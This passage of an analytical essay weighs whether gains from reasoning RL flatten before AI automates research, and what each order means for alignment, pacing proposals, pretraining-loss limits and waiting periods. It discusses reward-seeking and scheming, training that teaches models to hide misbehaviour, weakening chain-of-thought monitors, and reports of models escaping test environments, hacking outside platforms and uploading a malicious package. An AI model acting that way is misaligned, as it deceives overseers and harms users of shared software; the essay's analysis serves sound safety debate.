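| GPT-5, August 2025 | 10 hours | 15 hours | 45 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 15 hours | 20 hours | 48 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 29 hours | 37 hours | 71 hours |

The fast trend fits much better than the slower ones when measured from either of the first two models. Measured from Opus 4.6, however, 40 hours falls between the fast and slow trends, very close to Greenblatt's pace. This is only weak evidence of a slowdown during 2026, because METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 had an extremely wide margin of error. Still, it is a reason not to consider the predicted slowdown refuted, especially since *METR Time Horizons* allowed until 2027 for it to appear.

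METR estimated that the pace of research at Anthropic had doubled when the longest measured horizon, at 50 percent reliability, was about a work week. Both forecasts predicted a speedup only at much longer horizons. *METR Time Horizons* guessed that AI would roughly double the pace of companies' research when it could do six-month tasks, perhaps in early 2028. Greenblatt expected a substantial speedup once AI could do month-long tasks with 80 percent reliability, about four years away on his trend. Either AI needs much less autonomy to be useful in research than these forecasts assumed, or something other than AI caused more of the speedup than METR thinks.

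Greenblatt expected steady progress, and mentioned diminishing returns to RL on a fixed base model only as one way it could be slower. After GPT-5, he lowered his probability of full automation by the start of 2029 from 25 to 15 percent, because large RL runs had brought no sudden jump. He reversed that cut in April 2026. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives a probability of just under 30 percent by the end of 2028. It also forecasts time horizons of years or even decades by the end of 2026, but only for software tasks that are easy to check and don't need many new ideas.

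A more modest Redwood Research forecast looks more accurate. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* predicted that by early 2027 AI would make research engineering perhaps twice as fast and complete day-long engineering tasks more than half the time. Results on METR's tasks suggest that AI reached the second milestone early, but OpenAI's agents still finish fewer than half of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks.

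Ord measured the limit in tenfold increases of RL compute and gave no date. *METR Time Horizons* inferred that progress would soon return to its pre-2024 rate if Ord was right that longer thinking had driven most of the recent gains. Progress had not slowed to that rate by November 2026. But Ord's claim is about the cost of scaling RL, which companies don't publish, and better base models or training methods could have kept progress fast even if he is right.

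### The double-sigmoid forecast

Ge and colleagues looked for the slowdown directly in METR's data. They first fitted a single S-shaped curve to the time horizons of 15 leading models, the latest from November 2025. The curve's inflection point, where growth begins to slow, was June 6, 2025.

This kind of S-curve reaches half its final height at its inflection point. METR's estimates were 1 hour 32 minutes for o3 in April 2025 and 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5 that August, so the single curve's ceiling should be about 3 to 4.6 hours. Claude Opus 4.5 reached about 5 hours before the paper came out, and Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in the month it came out, which clearly rules out this version.

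The curve had looked good partly because Ge and colleagues scored the fit by squared errors in the horizon itself, not in its logarithm. Fithian gives GPT-4's horizon as 4 minutes, so a 10 percent error for GPT-5 counts more than 1,000 times as much as a 10 percent error for GPT-4. A curve that fits the last few models closely can therefore score best even if it fits the earlier ones badly.

Their second model separates the base model from reasoning:

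$$h(d) = \gamma_1\, b(d)\,\bigl(1 + \gamma_2\, r(d)\bigr)$$

For a model released on date *d*, *h* is the time horizon, *b* is the strength of the base model and *r* is the strength of its reasoning, which is included only for models trained to reason. The constants *γ*<sub>1</sub> and *γ*<sub>2</sub> set how much *b* and *r* contribute. Both *b* and *r* follow S-curves, with fitted inflection points in November 2024 for *b* and on June 6, 2026 for *r*.

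The two parts multiply, so reasoning can keep total growth looking exponential after base models level off. When reasoning levels off too, growth ends unless a third technology arrives. After June 2026, *r* can at most double, so several doublings of the time horizon after that date would refute the forecast. Fithian notes that METR's original chart ended with Claude Mythos in May 2026. The next comparable figure, in November, came from new tasks, so the time-horizon record can't yet show whether reasoning passed its inflection point in June.

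The assumption about base models looks worse, because the fit has them levelling off after 2024 but OpenAI's pretraining loss fell steeply in 2026. Ge and colleagues say they aren't offering a rigorous forecast and consider continued exponential growth plausible. Their more lasting point is that a long exponential trend can consist of separate bursts, and past bursts don't guarantee another.

### Todd's four explanations for early 2026

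Claude Mythos Preview gained about six months' worth of progress on Anthropic's index in two months. Todd considered four explanations: a fluke, an unusually large increase in training compute, general skills that make long tasks easier to learn, and faster research thanks to AI. He thought the first two were most plausible. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggested a much larger model, and Anthropic could not keep making models five times larger every few months.

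He doubted the fourth explanation. Staff said AI made them four times as productive, but he preferred Greenblatt's estimate of about 1.6 times. That would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast, too little to explain six months of progress in two months.

Todd also looked at revenue and chip prices. Combined revenue at the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Much of the rise in the growth rate came from fast-growing Anthropic making up more of the total, so growth could slow once Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI. The price of renting AI chips had risen 30 percent in four months, after years of falling about 30 percent a year. Prices would rise if AI labour were becoming more valuable, but a sudden fashion for coding agents would also raise them.

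He said the next one or two big releases would be a test, and Anthropic's later models kept scoring above the old trend, which makes a fluke less likely. METR has also ruled out faster growth in training compute as the main cause, though a single jump to a larger model could still explain part of the gain. Todd's estimate of a 1.2-fold speedup may still have been right for the spring, since METR thinks AI's share of the acceleration grew during the year.

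### Which assumptions produce the disagreement

Forecasters disagree partly about whether RL was a one-time boost or one of many advances that make up the trend. *METR Time Horizons* and Ge and colleagues treat it as a one-time boost and expect progress to slow when it ends. Greenblatt argued in 2025 that a long straight trend always contains large advances, and that companies move their effort to the next advance when an old one weakens. On that view, the gains from RL could flatten without visibly changing the trend, and the date they flattened would be weak evidence about when AI research will be automated.

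A second assumption is how far today's skills are from full automation. Greenblatt's median estimate was that AI would take around two years to go from reliably completing month-long tasks to automating research engineering, and he thought Kokotajlo expected a shorter gap. Measuring progress by uplift instead can reduce this kind of uncertainty. Raising the uplift required for an automated coder from 20-fold to 32-fold, the figure in the full AI Futures Model, adds only three and a half months to the forecast.

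Forecasters also disagree about whether the trend curves upward. Many expect it to, because an AI that can plan and correct itself over several weeks should manage several months. A commenter on Todd's essay objects that a junior developer who can finish a feature in a few weeks can't necessarily lead a project that takes years. If the commenter is right, each doubling of task length is at least as hard as the last, and RL has to keep producing gains for longer to reach the same threshold.

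### How the RL runway alone can reverse the order

The August uplift model can show how much depends on the runway. Suppose that the uplift minus one doubles every 5 months while RL keeps producing fast gains, and every 10 months afterwards. The second figure is invented. The automated coder is 4.25 doublings away in August 2026. If the runway lasts *M* months and ends before the coder arrives, the coder takes

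$$M + 10\left(4.25 - \frac{M}{5}\right) = 42.5 - M \text{ months}$$

| RL runway from August 2026 | RL gains flatten | Automated coder arrives | Which comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | February 2027 | August 2029 | Flattening, by 30 months |
| 12 months | August 2027 | February 2029 | Flattening, by 18 months |
| 18 months | February 2028 | August 2028 | Flattening, by 6 months |
| 24 months | August 2028 | May 2028 | Automation, by 3 months |

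Only the runway changes from row to row. Shortening it by a month makes the flattening come a month earlier. In the first three rows, it also delays the coder by a month, so the gap grows by two months.

Automation comes first if the runway lasts at least 21 months. The pace after the flattening affects only how long the company has to wait if the runway is too short. The required length depends on how fast uplift grows during the runway. Anthropic's staff surveys, once adjusted for the unusual strength of Mythos Preview, suggest that the uplift minus one doubles every 3.5 months. At that rate, 15 months of runway would be enough. A more demanding threshold would require a longer runway, such as 33 months if SAR corresponded to a 100-fold uplift and the doubling time were 5 months.

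We can't simply treat compute convergence as the end of the runway in this example. Kokotajlo based his 5-month estimate partly on surveys from September 2025 to April 2026, when RL compute at the leading companies was probably already near convergence. Uplift was still growing quickly then, so his estimate may already describe the pace after that kind of flattening. If so, the dates in the table depend on when returns to RL fall or good tasks run short, and no forecaster in the first table gives a date for either.

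## What each order would mean for alignment strategy

Alignment research tries to make AI systems reliably do what their developers intend, and to find out when they don't. If the gains from reasoning RL flatten first, people get more years to do this work. If automation comes first, they get far more research labour but perhaps only months to use it.

### More years to prepare

Anthropic considers a stall in AI progress unlikely, but expects that one would give governments and societies more time to adapt than the faster futures it describes. Davidson explained in the 2023 talk that this time matters because, if automated researchers made software progress ten times faster, a single year could bring a leap like the one from GPT-2 to almost GPT-4, which took four years. That leap would start from a system that could already do its developers' jobs, and dangerous new abilities might appear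 just as existing alignment methods stopped working.

Some of those methods are already getting weaker. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki, who expects the main ways of auditing a model's alignment to degrade further and models to get better at recognising tests and training. Companies rely heavily on monitors that read a model's chain of thought for signs of bad behaviour, and he thinks these monitors need a successor. People would have a better chance of finding a successor if they had five years rather than one.

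Some preparation can't go much faster, however many AI researchers help. Governments have to pass laws and negotiate agreements, and Anthropic notes that the verification systems for arms treaties took decades to build.

Even if AI stopped improving, though, some of the people who might otherwise spend the extra years preparing for stronger systems would be dealing with the effects of current ones. In the first weeks of Project Glasswing, a programme for securing software, Anthropic's Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities, and defenders now struggle to patch them fast enough.

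### What a delay could cost

Competitors could catch up if the gains flatten before automation arrives. Suppose the leading company's models gain 15 index points a year, and a rival follows the same path one year later, so it is 15 points behind. If the path then flattens to 7.5 points a year, the gap shrinks to 7.5 points once both companies are on the flatter part. More companies would then be close to automation when it arrived, perhaps including some careless ones. But the leader would still be a year ahead and could spend part of that year on extra safety tests. It would lose this advantage only if rivals copied its methods faster than it found new ones, which is more likely when new methods are scarce.

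Later automation would also give companies time to accumulate chips. If training compute keeps growing fourfold a year and automation comes two years later, a company will have 16 times as much compute when it arrives. The company could run 16 times as many automated researchers, each with as many experiments as before, so progress after automation could be much faster. People would have more time before automation and less afterwards. This would help if they can do most of the alignment work on today's models, but hurt if the important problems appear only in systems that can do research. Companies would accumulate fewer chips if disappointing progress made investors less willing to pay for them.

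If AI gets no better at research, safety researchers will have weaker tools too. They will have to do more of the alignment work themselves, and they will only be able to study the failures of weaker models.

### Spending AI labour on alignment

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all plan to rely more and more on AI for their safety work, as Cotra told the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. If automation came first, a company could assign thousands of automated researchers to alignment and hold back its capabilities research until those researchers had made enough progress. Anthropic thinks such systems might find solutions people have missed, or might be wise enough to halt development if they found none.

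In an invented example, 500 people work on alignment. A two-year delay gives them 1,000 researcher-years. If 10,000 automated researchers were each as good as one of these people, and had enough chips for their experiments, they would do the same amount of work in about five weeks.

The plan works only if alignment research keeps up with capabilities research. Suppose AI can instantly do 95 percent of the work in capabilities research but only 80 percent in alignment research. By Amdahl's law, capabilities research then goes 20 times faster and alignment research 5 times faster, so each step in capabilities comes with a quarter as much alignment work as before. A company could restore the balance by slowing its capabilities research to a quarter of its possible speed, but it might lose its lead to competitors that didn't slow down.

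Cotra also warns that checking all the research AI systems produce slows the work down, but that skipping checks may give those systems the power to take over. Anthropic worries that the rare misalignment in today's models could compound as those models build their successors, becoming more frequent and harder to understand.

Current systems have not earned that much trust. AI models have already broken out of their test environments and hacked outside platforms such as Hugging Face (Gangwar, 2026, *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*). Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the real public library of Python software.

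### How well AI does alignment research now

AI does alignment research best when it can measure the result. In the Anthropic experiment on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, agents far outperformed two human researchers. But Clark notes in *Import AI 467* that, to succeed, the project needed a person to give some of the agents good research directions.

The agents proposed their own hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with one another. People can use this kind of work without trusting the agents, because the problem has a clear, checkable score.

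However, a good score isn't enough to show that the agents have fixed an alignment problem. The result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models, and nobody can write a scoring rule for a failure they don't know how to measure. A strong model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would also look much like one the agents had fixed.

Judging which research is worth doing appears to be much harder for AI. When Anthropic tested models on next steps in research sessions, the best model usually beat the researchers where they had chosen poorly, but seldom where they had chosen well. Those sessions dealt with problems such as crashing training runs, so the test is only indirect evidence about alignment research.

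Anthropic suggests that research judgement may be one more ability that AI lacks for a while and then acquires, as happened with explaining why a joke is funny. Newer models did better than older ones on Anthropic's test, which gives this idea some support.

Clark describes a less encouraging test on complete research projects. Researchers gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, one about how to control the personas that language models adopt. The papers' authors then graded the AI's versions as conference submissions and rejected both, one strongly. The agents had solved the engineering problems, but they committed to a few ideas very early, ignored feedback on the design of their experiments and struggled to abandon approaches that weren't working. The test covered only two projects, and Anthropic has released stronger models since.

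Automated researchers can therefore probably already do useful alignment work on well-defined problems. The evidence that they could decide what to work on, or recognise when an apparent solution is wrong, is much weaker. Capabilities research needs judgement too, but it more often has a number to improve, such as the pretraining loss, so AI will probably speed up capabilities research more than alignment research.

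### How RL may make automated researchers less trustworthy

A model trained by RL may learn to do what its grader rewards, even when its users or developers want something else. This is called reward-seeking. A related worry is scheming, in which a model deceives people to pursue its own goals. Cotra had expected models to scheme more as they got smarter, especially once companies brought RL back. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed her for 80,000 Hours, said this had definitely happened. He added that research seemed to confirm her warning that training a model not to misbehave can teach it to hide its misbehaviour better.

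That is an interviewer's judgement rather than a measurement. Models changed in many other ways over the same years, so it is hard to tell how much of the change came from RL.

More varied training could plausibly strengthen reward-seeking, because working out what a grader rewards is useful in every environment. In a simplified example, a company divides 10,000 training steps equally among its environments.

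| Number of environments | Steps that can reward a trick specific to one environment | Steps that can reward a strategy that works in all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 |

With more environments, the model gets less practice at each specific trick but just as much at working out what graders reward. Variety also reinforces careful reasoning and checking one's work, because these help in every environment. A reward-seeking model has to do the work well if the grader scores it accurately, but it has a reason to produce alignment research that only looks good if the grader can't tell the difference.

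This is a problem in either order. If automation comes first because reasoning RL kept working for years, the automated researchers will have had years more of the training that can encourage reward-seeking. An early flattening would help only if companies did less RL in response, and a company short of good tasks might use worse ones instead. Anthropic has thousands of RL environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents of misaligned behaviour, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). Adding more varied tasks, an obvious remedy for a shortage, could also favour reward-seeking.

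### Proposals to slow development

People could also try to create more time on purpose, which the industry calls pacing. In 2026 about 1,337 employees of AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier*, which Clark reprints in full. The signatories include chief scientists and co-founders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence. They warn that AI capabilities could outrun people's ability to understand or control them. Because competition makes it hard for any company or country to slow down alone, they ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together, though they do not ask for a slowdown itself.

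Amodei went further that September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access employees have, that democratic governments and industry jointly govern the pace of AI, and that the United States coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also outlines a law that would require risk assessments, testing, audits, and evaluators inside companies, and would limit both AI's role in improving itself and the pace of the most advanced AI. He still opposes stopping altogether, because he thinks that people can build AI safely and that authoritarian states must not get there first.

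Anthropic has begun to act on this by itself. It postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. It is also moving more than 100 staff to safety work, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. If Anthropic's models improve twice as fast as they used to, a six-week delay forgoes as much progress as a twelve-week delay once did.

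Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts the strategy behind these steps. Amodei wants Anthropic to set an example that other companies feel pressure to follow, and says this works best if Anthropic is in the lead. But staying in the lead also pushes the others to go faster. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's standards are still far too low to justify staying in the lead, especially since Amodei accepts that a company can also set an example from second place.

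Anthropic acknowledges that a company that pauses alone mainly changes who is in the lead. It would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Verification is hard because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo and uses general-purpose chips. Any agreement would also have to settle what triggers a pause, what ends it and who decides. A flattening of RL gains would slow every company that depends on RL without requiring verification or an agreement, but nobody can choose when it happens.

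### A waiting period for new models

Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help improve future ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could get longer. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic delays AI training and proposes speed limit* (2026).

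A two-week wait makes little difference today, but it matters more as development speeds up. The table shows how much longer each generation of models would take if all research had to stop during the wait.

| Time to develop a new model without a wait | With a 14-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 1.1 times as long | 1.75 times as long |
| 30 days | 1.5 times as long | 4 times as long |
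| 10 days | 2.4 times as long | 10 times as long |

A 90-day wait would allow at most about four generations a year, however good the automated researchers became. This would rule out the most extreme kind of explosion, in which the time between generations shrinks towards zero. The effect would be smaller than the table shows, because a company could continue research with older models during the wait and try to make each generation a bigger improvement. Still, evaluators would have a guaranteed 90 days to examine each model before it helped build the next.

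### Limits on pretraining loss

Pachocki proposes that companies set shared limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. No company would train past a limit until people had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitors. The companies would then set the next limit. Cotra called loss "a natural metric to track" in a comment that Don't Worry About the Vase reprinted.

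However, companies can't directly compare their current loss figures. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. Dividing a text's total loss by its number of characters would fix this, but companies would also need a common test text that none of them had trained on.

Kaplan agrees that companies should share such data, but objects that a limit on loss ignores the capability RL adds. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which had a higher loss but was more capable. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) summarises the argument that companies might pretrain smaller models and then train them with more RL. Kaplan thinks this could lead to worse misalignment than the pretraining it replaced. Anthropic's evidence that flawed RL environments contributed to recent incidents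 partly supports that concern, but doesn't compare the two approaches directly.

This loophole is more serious if RL can still improve models a lot. If RL gains have flattened, companies that move effort into RL gain little, and a limit on loss slows them down. If RL is still producing large gains, the limit may mostly change how companies improve their models. It would still have some effect, because in the chess and mathematics experiments, models with worse pretraining gained less from each tenfold increase in RL compute.

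Lorica mentions another of Anthropic's concerns, that companies could use the wait to find better training methods. Loss might then fall suddenly once people lifted the limit. Pachocki's plan for successive limits would help if the steps between them were small.

Kaplan would add three other measurements: how capable a model is after all its training, how well it can evade monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. A capability score would include the gains from RL. The speedup is a less practical basis for a limit. Even with access to Anthropic's records, METR could only put it between about 1.3 and 3 times the old pace, so a company could sincerely believe it was above or below a limit of 2 times.

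If regulators limit compute, they don't have to choose between restricting pretraining and restricting RL. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) work out what such a limit should cover. They want to restrict the compute companies use to improve capabilities but leave them compute for safety research. Companies would have an incentive to relabel capabilities work as safety work, so the rule counts doubtful cases as capabilities work. It largely ignores activities that use very little compute. However, if automated researchers kept making software more efficient, companies could achieve more with the same allowance, and regulators would have to keep lowering it.

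### Which measures depend on the order

Outside evaluators are useful in both cases because they can check whether AI is taking over research and whether RL gains are flattening, neither of which the public can see well. They need the right to publish enough evidence for others to check their conclusions, a right METR did not have at Anthropic. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regular public figures on how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. The compute figures would be more informative if they showed RL separately from pretraining.

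Better RL environments also make sense under either order, because flawed ones can train bad behaviour into a model whether or not it ever automates research. Stronger security makes sense too, because someone who steals a copy of a leading model gets all its abilities but isn't bound by the developer's obligations.

The value of other measures depends more on which comes first:

| Measure | If RL gains flatten first | If automation comes first |
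|---|---|---|
| Limit on pretraining loss | Hard to get around through RL | Easier to get around while RL still works |
| Waiting period for new models | Modest effect while people run the research | Larger effect as each generation takes less time |
| Automated alignment research | Helps with problems that people define | Probably necessary for alignment to keep up |
| New institutions and treaties | Years to build them | Mostly limited to what already exists |

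Someone who expects the gains to flatten first still has a good reason to prepare for automation. A company that develops tools for checking automated researchers before it needs them spends some money early, but has the tools ready. If it waits instead and the gains don't flatten first, it may have only months to develop them, while the systems it needs to check are already doing its research.

Davidson advised companies to have outside oversight and strong security in place by the time the warning signs appeared. The signs he listed were faster software progress, AI that completes difficult research tasks by itself, and large productivity gains among staff who use AI. By November 2026, Anthropic had reported some evidence of all three.
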